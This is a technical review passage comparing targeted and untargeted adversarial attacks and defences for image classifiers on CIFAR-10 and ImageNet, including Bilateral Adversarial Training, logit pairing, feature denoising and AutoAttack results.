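Wang and Zhang's Bilateral Adversarial Training tried to achieve multi-step robustness with close to the computation of one-step training. They expected untargeted steps to leak labels. They also considered the least likely class too weak a target, because a small change seldom makes an image look like something very different, so they targeted the most confusing class instead. To test this choice, they trained six CIFAR-10 models with one-step attacks at 8/255, varying only the attack's goal and whether it started from a random point.

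| Goal of the training attack | Random start | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under seven-step untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | no | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | no | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing class | no | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Away from the true class | yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
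| Most confusing class | yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Without random starts, only training on examples that targeted the most confusing class produced a model with any resistance to PGD. With random starts, this method did about as well as untargeted training, and targeting the least likely class did more than 12 points worse than both. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, because the comparison holds the number of steps and the budget fixed. It also shows that random starts provide much of the benefit that designers had hoped to get from targets.

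The full method alters the label as well as the image. Ordinary training gives the true class a weight of 1. Wang and Zhang move a portion s of that weight to the wrong classes. The share for wrong class k depends on v_k = −log p_k, which is large for unlikely classes:

weight of class k = s · (v_k − v_min + γ) / Σ (v_j − v_min + γ), summed over the wrong classes j

Here v_min belongs to the most confusing class, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. In the toy cat example, the method pushes the image towards "dog" but moves the label towards "truck". If the true class must keep nine times the weight of any other, the new label is about 0.90 cat, 0.10 truck and 0.0003 dog. This trains the model to give "dog" a low probability on an image altered to raise that probability.

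On CIFAR-10, the full method with longer training reached 57.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 47.6% for Wang and Zhang's own copy of Mądry's model. Most of the gain came from the altered labels. With ordinary labels, training on examples targeted at the most confusing class gave 43.4%, and training with untargeted steps gave 42.9%. Label smoothing, which spreads the moved weight evenly over the wrong classes, raised these figures to 53.3% and 49.0%. The method is also designed to produce small gradients, which can make PGD miss adversarial images that still exist. Wang and Zhang ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps and tried a margin loss, but because the defence is built around one wrong class, attacking every wrong class in turn would have been a better test.

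On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255, one-step training caused severe label leaking even when the target was the most confusing class, so two steps were used instead. The result was compared with feature denoising, an ImageNet defence that trains on random targets.

| Defence (152-layer network) | Clean accuracy | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 100 steps | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 100 steps |
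|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 63.9% | 19.8% | 7.4% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
| Feature denoising | 62.3% | 17.1% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

Bilateral Adversarial Training did better than feature denoising on untargeted attacks, but its lead shrank from 2.7 points at 10 steps to 0.1 at 100 steps, where neither model retained much accuracy. Under 100-step random-target attacks, feature denoising led by 15.1 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that it led because it was trained on the kind of attack used in the test and used far more computation, with 30 attack steps per training image instead of two. More computation should also help against untargeted attacks, where feature denoising did not lead, so the match between training and test targets probably explains at least part of the gap. However, the networks also differ in design, and no run changed only the target.

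### Random targets in multi-step training

In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) took two established methods that train on multi-step attacks and switched the training attack to random targets on CIFAR-10. The methods were standard adversarial training and TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty if an attack can change the model's output. They then measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack, which counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. The table also includes their own method, which gives each label two classes.

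| Training method | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | untargeted | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| Standard adversarial training | random target | about 88% | 45.94% |
| TRADES | untargeted | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES | random target | 85.99% | 52.32% |
| Two classes per label | untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| Two classes per label | random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
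| Two classes per label | least likely class | 95.67% | 34.42% |

Using random targets in standard adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 5.58 points in Levi and Kontorovich's comparison on CIFAR-10. The curved loss surface of one-step training can't explain the drop, because the attack took many steps. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so a random target is often the nearest one. The drop could well be larger on ImageNet, which has many more classes, but Levi and Kontorovich didn't test that.

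Clean accuracy also rose by almost three points, as one would expect from any weaker training attack. Part of the loss in robustness may therefore have little to do with which boundary the attack approached. Testing with random-target attacks would help separate the explanations, since a model that had learned mainly about random targets should resist them unusually well.

TRADES lost only 0.76 points. Levi and Kontorovich don't give a reason, but the method's objective suggests one. As *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, sets it out, TRADES minimises

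L(x, y) + β · [ the maximum of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) over all changes δ within the budget ]

where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities for the attacked image have moved from those for the clean image:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

The standard inner attack in TRADES searches only for a change in the model's output and does not use the true label. The TRADES weight β is usually 6 on CIFAR-10.

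Standard adversarial training scores an attacked image only by the probability of the true class. TRADES compares the probabilities of all classes, so an image pushed towards "truck" is also penalised for any shift in "dog". This matters most when the model is unsure of an image, because the other classes then count for more in the penalty, and such images usually lie close to a boundary. A TRADES model may therefore still learn something about the nearest wrong class from a poorly aimed attack. Its clean accuracy changed by only 1.07 points, which also suggests that the switch to targeted examples altered it less. But no experiment has isolated the penalty as the cause.

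### Why one method kept random targets

Levi and Kontorovich's method treats attacked images as separate classes. A CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs instead of 10, including "cat" for ordinary images of cats and "adversarial cat" for attacked ones. The model picks the output with the highest probability, and either of these two counts as "cat". The idea is that two simple boundaries may be easier to learn than one complicated boundary around both kinds of image.

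Levi and Kontorovich chose random targets, even though untargeted training gave this method its best robust accuracy. They said they wanted to lose as little clean accuracy as possible, and random targets kept it at 95.01%, close to the 95.43% of an ordinary model. They also wanted each adversarial class to contain varied examples, and feared that untargeted attacks would keep producing examples in the same few regions.

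In their design, an untargeted attack on a cat can also fail by moving from "cat" to "adversarial cat", which still counts as correct after the two outputs are merged. They avoid this by drawing a random target from the 18 outputs that don't belong to the true label. They note that restricting an untargeted attack to the original ten classes would also avoid the problem.

Another of their experiments supports the choice better than these arguments do. They varied the weight of the adversarial classes in the training loss (1 by default). At a weight of 4, the method reached 93.24% clean accuracy and 44.47% robust accuracy, both higher than untargeted training at the default weight. A designer who wants more robustness from this method can therefore get it without giving up random targets. The comparison is one-sided, since untargeted training might also improve at another weight. Every version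 also remains well below the 51.52% robust accuracy of standard adversarial training.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) also adds extra outputs, called dummy classes, to raise clean accuracy. Its tests included ten-step PGD attacks at random targets, drawn from either the original or the dummy classes. Both kinds of attack were less effective than untargeted PGD, so the extra classes did not give targeted attacks an advantage, at least with one random target at a time.

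### Training methods since 2025

Researchers have recently given little attention to the choice of targets in adversarial training. Salvatore and colleagues describe targeted attacks as less common, and the fast-training methods that Zhao's group compared still use untargeted attacks. A designer who wants a high score on an untargeted benchmark has little reason to train on targeted examples, since random targets lower that score in standard adversarial training.

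Some training methods now use information about particular wrong classes in other ways. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) starts from the robust confusion matrix, which records how often attacked images of each class receive each wrong answer. The paper derives a bound on the error rate of the worst-protected class that depends partly on the matrix's spectral norm, a measure of its overall size. Penalising that norm during training raised robust accuracy for the worst class. This method uses the pattern of confusions in the loss, whereas Wang and Zhang used the most likely confusion to choose the attack's target.

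A training method that uses no target class can also affect targeted and untargeted attacks differently. In the 2026 paper *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, models with higher clean accuracy resisted PGD better but did slightly worse against an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The proposed explanation is that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image towards an unspecified wrong class, but give an attacker a clearer direction towards a specific one. The effect is small, with accuracy under the margin attack staying between 50% and 50.5% across the training settings tested.

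## ImageNet defences trained and tested with random target classes

Levi and Kontorovich measured how much random targets weaken defences on CIFAR-10 by training the same methods with and without them. The best-known ImageNet defences of 2018 can't be compared this way because their designers used targeted attacks for both training and testing. When other researchers ran untargeted attacks on the published networks, accuracy fell below 8%, much lower than the designers had reported.

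### The dog-breed argument

Designers chose targeted attacks for ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed there just by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which Kurakin and colleagues called an uninteresting mistake. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because those datasets have few classes, all easy to tell apart.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, made the same point with the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. They attacked published ImageNet defences using random target classes, which they considered harder to reach and more meaningful. Two defences that altered each image before classifying it fell to 0% accuracy. Because the researchers were trying to break the defences, choosing the harder goal made their result more convincing.

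Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the advice to a defence. Citing the dog-breed argument, they used targeted attacks for all their ImageNet training and for every ImageNet accuracy they reported. In the first version of their paper, from February 2018, Athalye and colleagues wrote only that targeted attacks give a more meaningful measure. The later conference version limits this to evaluating attacks, and adds that a defender's harder task is to show robustness to untargeted ones. Kannan's group posted its paper in March, so it was probably working from the first version and may not have seen this important qualification. Engstrom and colleagues made the same distinction between attackers and defenders in their reply to logit pairing.

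Random targets are a poor way to set aside confusions between similar breeds, though the argument for doing so has some force, since such errors may do no harm. Suppose an attacker tries to make a model label a husky as a teapot. If the model labels it "aeroplane" instead, the error is serious, but the target success rate counts the attack as a failure. Accuracy counts that error, but it also counts a label of "malamute", which is the kind of mistake meant to be set aside. Kannan's group aimed the attack away from breed confusions but reported accuracy, which still counted any that occurred.

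Other measures deal with the problem more directly. An evaluator could group similar classes and count a prediction as an error only if it falls outside the true class's group, much as Bauer's group-based measure does. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five highest scores, so many confusions between breeds don't count as errors there either. Kannan and colleagues reported it alongside ordinary accuracy, and neither measure requires the attack to have a random target.

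### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give a clean image and its attacked version the same label. Kannan and colleagues also wanted the model to learn that these two images are more alike than two different images of the same class. They therefore penalised differences between the two sets of logits:

total loss = J + λ · [ the average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² over the images in a batch ]

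J is the classification loss on clean and attacked images together, z(x) is the list of logits for image x, x′ is the attacked version, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The two-pixel cat shows why this might help when the training attack is badly aimed. With a budget of 0.6, the attack aimed at "truck" moved the logits from (6, 3, 0) to (4.8, 4.2, 1.8), a squared distance of 6.12. The untargeted attack moved them to (4.8, 5.4, −0.6), a squared distance of 7.56. The targeted image had less than half the classification loss of the untargeted one, but its pairing penalty was 81% as large. Part of that penalty came from the "dog" logit, even though the attack was aimed at "truck".

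On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network for about six days on 53 graphics processors. At 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy and 55.4% top-5 accuracy, compared with 3.9% and 10.3% for the same kind of training without the penalty. These were the lowest accuracies across a set of attacks that aimed at random or least-likely classes and took at most 10 steps.

Ten steps were too few. Using the designers' own evaluation code, Engstrom and colleagues found that raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of the attack for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets and a maximum perturbation of 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly, assigned 98.6% to the attacker's target and put the remaining 0.8% in other wrong classes. Under untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinary network also had roughly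 0% accuracy at this perturbation size, so logit pairing had made the attack slower but no less successful. Plots of the loss showed a bumpier surface around some images, which would explain why the attack needed more steps.

Logit pairing therefore failed against the targeted attacks it was meant to stop. Because this model had almost no protection against targeted attacks, the result is no evidence that such protection fails to carry over to untargeted ones.

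Kannan and colleagues privately acknowledged the finding but told Engstrom's group that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. That is consistent with the architectures, since the paper describes an Inception network and Engstrom's group attacked a residual network from the official code release. The new attack therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure, but it leaves the figure with little support, because the only published evidence for it is a test of at most 10 steps, and the released model lost its apparent robustness under longer attacks.

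### Feature denoising

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) followed the two earlier papers in using random targets for training and white-box testing. Its defence held up much better against these targeted attacks than the earlier defences did, which makes it a more useful case for checking whether such defences also stop untargeted attacks.

The method starts from an observation about feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that a network computes from an image. An adversarial change that is slight in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, and produces strong activity in parts of the feature maps where the image shows nothing relevant. Xie and colleagues added four blocks to a 152-layer network to smooth this noise away. In the best version, each block replaces the features at position i with a weighted average over all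 positions j:

y_i = (1/C) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_j is the list of features at position j, f is a weight that depends on the features at both positions, and C makes the weights add up to 1. Smoothing can also remove useful information, so the block passes the result through a small learned layer and adds it back to the original features.

The network learned only from attacked images. For each one, PGD took 30 steps towards a random target class, with a budget of 16 on the 256-level pixel scale, essentially the same as the 16/255 in the other papers. The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, also attacked with random targets, and counted an image as correct if the model gave its true class.

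| Network | Clean accuracy | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training with denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and the blocks added about three points. Accuracy had nearly stopped falling by 1,000 to 2,000 attack steps, so the 42.6% figure isn't due to stopping the attack too soon, as the figure for logit pairing may have been.

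A related network also won a 2018 competition. It faced 48 unknown attackers and correctly classified every attacker's version of 50.6% of the images. The perturbation budget was twice the one used in training, but the attackers had no access to the network's gradients, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform against an untargeted attacker with that access.

### Untargeted attacks on the same networks

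Qin and colleagues attacked the two published networks from Xie's group at 16/255, both with random targets and without a target. They also tested a network trained with their own linearity penalty, which uses no target class, and repeated the comparison at 4/255 with newly trained networks.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random-target success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
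| Adversarial training, published | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising, published | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Linearity penalty | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training, recreated | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising, recreated | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Linearity penalty | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The published denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy in Xie's test, which used 2,000 attack steps towards random targets, but only 7.5% in Qin's test, which used an untargeted attack. The random-target attack made the network misclassify about 35% of the images it otherwise classified correctly, compared with about 89% for the untargeted attack.

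Qin and colleagues trained their recreation of the denoising network with 30 PGD steps, but they don't say whether they used random targets, as in the original, or the usual untargeted objective by which they define adversarial training. Its 38.9% accuracy is therefore not evidence of what training on random targets achieves at 4/255.

It does show that, at the smaller budget, a random-target test reveals little about robustness to untargeted attacks. Four of the 1,000 random-target attacks reached their targets, the same number as for the linearity network, whose accuracy under untargeted attack was 8.1 points higher. Another version of the linearity network, trained without one term of the penalty, had about the same accuracy under untargeted attack (41.3%) as the recreated adversarially trained network, but random-target attacks succeeded against it almost four times as often (1.9% of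 the time).

### Differences between the two tests

The 42.6% and 7.5% figures come from two groups whose tests differed in more than the attacker's goal. Xie's group used all 50,000 validation images, while Qin's used the first 1,000. With 1,000 images, the 7.5% figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, and the network's clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher on the smaller set. Both differences are far too small to explain the 35-point gap.

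Differences in the attacks could matter more. Xie's attack took up to 2,000 steps of fixed size from one random start. Qin's took 200 steps of shrinking size and used the difference between two logits as its loss. It ran from 20 random starts and counted as successful if any run succeeded. Qin and colleagues found that the logit difference lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy did, and that their optimiser (Adam, which adapts its steps to past gradients) was stronger than steps based on the gradient's sign. Some of the extra damage in their test could therefore come from a better search.

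Their own random-target attack controls for this, because it used the same images, optimiser and number of restarts as their untargeted attack. The untargeted attack left 92.5% of images misclassified, while the random-target attack reached its target on 38%. The 92.5% includes the 33.2% of images that the network misclassified before any attack, and the 38% leaves out images that ended up in other wrong classes, so accuracy under the random-target attack was at most 62% and may have been much lower.

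Wang and Zhang tested the same ImageNet network with both kinds of attack. At 100 steps, the network they list as feature denoising had 41.7% accuracy with random targets and 7.3% without a target, so the two accuracies are still 34 points apart when both come from the same paper. This is probably Xie's network without denoising blocks, because its clean accuracy and its accuracy under 10 random-target steps match that network's. If so, Qin's 6.3% for the same published network is close to Wang and Zhang's 7.3%, even though the attacks differed.

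The gap is therefore real, but training on random targets may not be its cause. At 16/255, the linearity penalty, which uses no target, gave 6.1% accuracy under untargeted attack. Wang and Zhang trained towards the most confusing class and reached 7.4% at 100 steps. The two networks trained on random targets scored 6.3% and 7.5% in Qin's test. These results are all within 1.4 points of one another, so they don't suggest that a different choice of target would have made a network resistant to untargeted attacks at this budget.

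Weak evidence suggests that training on random targets gave some extra protection against them. Attacks reached their targets on 38% to 40% of images for Xie's networks and on 43.8% for the linearity network, although all three did about equally badly under untargeted attack. But the linearity network had much lower clean accuracy, and its training used 10 steps per image instead of 30. A proper test would train two otherwise identical ImageNet networks, one on random targets and one on untargeted attacks, and try both kinds of attack on each. None of these groups did this.

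### Whether 16/255 is too large a change

Qin and colleagues suspect that the scores are also low because a budget of 16/255 is too large, allowing an attack to change what a person sees. In their example, a photograph of a bobsled on a white background, the attack removed the kerb beside the track and drew faint images on the white areas. If what the picture shows has changed, the model's new answer is not clearly a mistake.

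Kurakin and colleagues had judged the same budget very differently in 2016. They limited changes to at most 16 because people would see them only as slight noise, if at all. Both observations could be right, because the two groups attacked different kinds of model. Kurakin's group attacked an ordinary network, which fine, noise-like changes can fool. Qin's group attacked a network trained to resist such changes, so the attack had to draw or erase parts of objects. Qin's group found a similar difference on CIFAR-10, where changes made against a model with misleading gradients looked like random noise, while those made against a model trained with the linearity penalty did not.

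The bobsled is one photograph, attacked on one model, and Qin and colleagues did not measure how people classify the altered images. Only a study with human viewers could show how many of the errors at 16/255 are mistakes that a person would not make. Still, the example is a good reason not to read 7.5% as a pure measure of the classifier's faults, and a reason to prefer a smaller budget for comparing defences.

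Both kinds of attack had the same budget, so even if it was large enough to alter the picture, that doesn't justify relying on the random-target test. The two measures also disagree at 4/255, where each pixel can move only a quarter as far as at 16/255. The untargeted attack made the recreated denoising network misclassify about 44% of the images it otherwise classified correctly, while the random-target attack succeeded on 0.4% of images.

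The dog-breed argument is also weaker at the larger budget. At 16/255, random-target attacks succeeded 38% of the time against the published denoising network, so the average image could be turned into about 380 of the 999 wrong classes, too many to explain as confusion between similar breeds. At 4/255 the average is only about four classes, which could well be lookalikes. Qin and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the untargeted attack produced, so the share of harmless confusions at the smaller budget is unknown.

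### ImageNet benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Current practice uses the smaller budget and untargeted scoring. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, reports that RobustBench lists 30 robust ImageNet models and scores them with AutoAttack at 4/255.

AutoAttack does use targets in its search. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: an untargeted form of PGD with automatic step sizes, a targeted form of it, a targeted attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Each targeted part tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. For a photograph of a husky, these are likely to include other sled dogs. AutoAttack therefore searches for confusions between similar classes, which designers in 2018 had tried to leave out.

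Qin and colleagues didn't try every wrong class in their ImageNet tests, because a single evaluation could take several days even on 50 graphics processors. Testing only the nine classes that AutoAttack targets takes far less computation, and attacks aimed at those classes are the most likely to succeed.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured a range of RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. The table shows five of them and the year each defence appeared.

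| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2020) | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (2022) | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Swin-B (2024) | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S with a convolutional stem (2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

Other models on the leaderboard score higher than these. Qin's 47.0% was the best published result at this budget in 2019, but it was measured with a different attack, so the difference between it and 53.6% is only a rough guide to progress.

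The choice of attack can still change which defence looks better. The 2024 Wide ResNet is 2.4 points ahead of XCiT-S12 under PGD but 0.7 points behind under AutoAttack. That 0.7-point gap is only seven images, so the two are best regarded as equal under AutoAttack, the stronger test. The Wide ResNet's six-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack is harder to dismiss, because AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 60 images on which 100 steps of PGD had failed.

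## Defences that use no target class

Many defences do not use a target class. Some train the model on untargeted attacks, while others compress, randomise or rebuild the image before the model classifies it. These designs do not distinguish between targeted and untargeted attacks, so any protection should apply to both. Tests on adversarially trained models mostly support this. It is less clear that defences that alter the image stop either kind of attack, because a targeted attack often fails to produce the target class even without a defence.

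### How these defences work, and whether the goal should matter

Standard adversarial training trains a model mostly on inputs altered to resemble the nearest wrong classes. Reaching a more distant class takes a larger change to the input, so the training should also protect against targeted attacks.

The other defences act on the adversarial pattern and leave the boundaries between classes roughly unchanged. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to a coarser scale, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A denoiser is a trained network that predicts the pattern and subtracts it. Diffusion purification adds noise to mask the pattern, then cleans up the result with a model trained to turn noise into natural images. Randomised defences resize the image or add noise differently each time, so an attacker can't tune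 the pattern to one exact computation.

None of these methods uses a target class, but they can still affect the two kinds of attack differently. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region of one class. That region may be narrow, so a slight disturbance can push the image out of it and into another wrong class. For example, with a budget of 1.8, the targeted change (+1.8, +1) to the two-pixel cat makes the classifier answer "truck", and the untargeted change (−1.8, +1.8) makes it answer "dog". Suppose a randomised defence then shifts the second pixel by 0.3, up or down with equal probability.

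| Shift in the second pixel | Logits after the attack on "truck" (cat, dog, truck) | Answer | Logits after the untargeted attack | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0, 4.2, 4.6 | truck | 2.4, 10.2, −1.8 | dog |
| +0.3 | 3.4, 5.1, 4.9 | dog | 1.8, 11.1, −1.5 | dog |
| −0.3 | 4.6, 3.3, 4.3 | cat | 3.0, 9.3, −2.1 | dog |

The defence cuts the target success rate from 100% to 0%, but it restores the right answer only half the time and does nothing against the untargeted attack. A targeted attacker who knows about the shift and has a budget of 1.9 can still succeed by using (+1.9, +1.04), which gives "truck" whichever way the pixel moves.

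### Adversarially trained models under both attacks

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tested one defended model against both targeted and untargeted attacks. Their method, SEAT, trains on one-step untargeted attacks and penalises sharp curvature in the loss, which is meant to prevent the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model under three forms of PGD.

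| Attack | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 53.98% | 53.02% |
| Random target | 70.24% | 70.11% |
| Least likely class | 73.08% | 73.05% |

The model's clean accuracy was about 80%. The untargeted attack lowered it by some 27 points, targeting a random class by 10, and targeting the least likely class by 7. Even the accuracy under untargeted PGD overstates the model's robustness, since AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 44% and 46%, depending on the version. Li and Yu didn't run the targeted attacks on an undefended model, so it's impossible to tell from their table how much of the resistance came from training.

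In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) built an attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong (untargeted) or assigns to the target class (targeted). The attack follows the class boundary back towards the original image and reports the smallest change it finds. They ran both forms on six models, and the table gives the median Euclidean distances from the original images.

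| Model | Dataset | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| Provable defence | MNIST | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| No defence | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |

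Neither the provable defence nor defensive distillation uses a target class. The provable defence trains on an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Defensive distillation trains with a raised softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits. Logit pairing does use a target class, and it appears here only because Brendel and colleagues included it.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model's untargeted distance is about four times the distance to the easiest target for Carlini and Wagner's undefended model. Its targeted distance is about three and a half times the undefended model's distance to a random target. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differ, and one study gives means and the other medians. But it suggests that untargeted training increased the distance to the other classes by almost as large a factor as the distance to the nearest one.

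Two pairs of models reverse their ranking between the untargeted and targeted columns. Logit pairing looks worse than no defence under untargeted attack and better under targeted attack, but its images were much smaller, so its distances aren't comparable with those of the undefended network. On MNIST, adversarial training does slightly better than distillation against untargeted attacks and clearly worse against targeted ones, though whether this reversal appears depends on the attack.

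| Attack | Adversarial training, untargeted | Distillation, untargeted | Adversarial training, targeted | Distillation, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 3.24 | 1.09 | 4.79 | 2.09 |
| Decoupling direction and norm | 1.59 | 1.07 | 2.22 | 2.09 |
| Brendel and colleagues' | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 2.05 |

Adversarial training looks like the strongest defence against both targeted and untargeted attacks when tested with the two older attacks. The new attack finds adversarial examples for the distilled model at almost the same distances as before, but cuts the distances for the adversarially trained model to about a third of what Carlini and Wagner's attack had found. Much of the adversarially trained model's apparent lead therefore came from the older attacks missing closer adversarial examples.

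The reversal also depends on how distance is measured. This model was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, not small Euclidean changes, and by the per-pixel measure it outperforms distillation under both types of attack. Under untargeted attack, it kept 49.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.33, while distillation kept 31.2% at only 0.1. Under targeted attack, it kept 56.0% at 0.35, while distillation kept 50.5% at 0.15. Brendel and colleagues chose different budgets for targeted and untargeted attacks, so these accuracies don't measure how much harder one type was than the other.

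Dong and colleagues covered more defences, running targeted and untargeted attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. For the targeted attacks, they drew one random target class per image. They plot the targeted results over a range of perturbation budgets and numbers of attack steps, and conclude from the whole set of results that PGD-based adversarial training gave the most robust models. The ranking changes they discuss come from the budget and the number of steps, not from the attacker's goal. For example, TRADES beats standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 but loses to it at 0.15.

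### When an attack is too weak to tell

The same benchmark shows how easily a defence that alters the image can look better than it is. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under untargeted attacks only.

| Model | Clean | Repeated gradient steps, full knowledge | Same attack, transferred | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
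| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% |

For the full-knowledge column, Dong and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence. They used an approximate gradient for steps that have no useful one, such as JPEG compression, and averaged the gradient over many draws when the model was random. JPEG compression protected only 3.2% of images against the adapted attack.

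The transferred images came from a TRADES model, or from a standard adversarially trained model when TRADES itself was under attack. The undefended network does as well as the adversarially trained one in that column only because the images transferred poorly. The query attack estimates the gradient from the model's output probabilities, and random variation in those probabilities makes the estimate unreliable. The noisy network therefore ranks first under this attack, but a different query attack brought it down to 48.6%, level with standard adversarial training.

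Targeted attacks make this problem worse, because the search must reach one chosen class instead of any wrong one. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, ran query attacks on an ordinary, undefended ImageNet network. With 10,000 queries and a Euclidean limit of 2 on the perturbation, their attack succeeded on 94.6% of images when untargeted and 23.4% when targeted. The older Square Attack succeeded on 85.6% when untargeted and 8.1% when targeted. An evaluator who ran only the targeted Square Attack would have judged the network safe on nearly 92% of images. When Reza and colleagues doubled the limit and allowed 30,000 queries, their targeted attack succeeded on 97.3%.

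### Denoisers and the 2017 competition

The winning defence in the 2017 competition was a denoiser, described by Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They first trained a network to restore the clean image pixel by pixel. It removed much of the noise but hardly helped, because the classifier's layers amplified what was left. They then trained the denoiser to make the classifier's late-layer values match those for the clean image, which requires neither a true label nor a target class.

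On ImageNet images attacked at 16/255, the pixel-based denoiser left accuracy at 13.8%, about the same as no defence (14.4%), while the denoiser trained to match the logits raised it to 69.2%. A denoiser trained on 750 of the classes also raised accuracy on images from the other 250, from 15.3% to 65.7%. It had therefore not just learned what particular classes look like, which is a good reason to expect that its effect doesn't depend on the attack's target.

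However, the successful denoiser left more noise in the pixels than the attack had put there, so it was partly adding its own counter-pattern. Liao and colleagues say that its ability depends on the attacks in its training set, and a counter-pattern learned from one kind of attack might not work against another. They don't report separate results for targeted and untargeted attacks. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the attacks in their "white-box" tests didn't take the denoiser into account. Kurakin and colleagues say in their report on the competition that defences of this type fail once the attacker knows about them.

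In the competition, the denoiser classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly, averaged over targeted and untargeted attacks. Even if all its errors had come from untargeted attacks, its average accuracy on those would have been above 91%. But these averages include many weak attacks, so they conceal how poorly a defence can do against the strongest ones. The denoiser's accuracy was only 11.8% against the attack that was most effective on it. Random resizing and padding, which came second, averaged 92.4% but got 25.2% against its most effective attack. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th.

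### Targeted attacks that missed

Several competition teams found that their targeted attacks worked only on models they had access to. One team's ten-step targeted attacks, each built on a single network, lowered other networks' accuracy but hardly ever produced the chosen class. The team that won both attack tracks also found that targeted examples did not transfer, so it attacked the public models that defenders were likely to use. Its 40% target success rate is probably due largely to guessing those models correctly.

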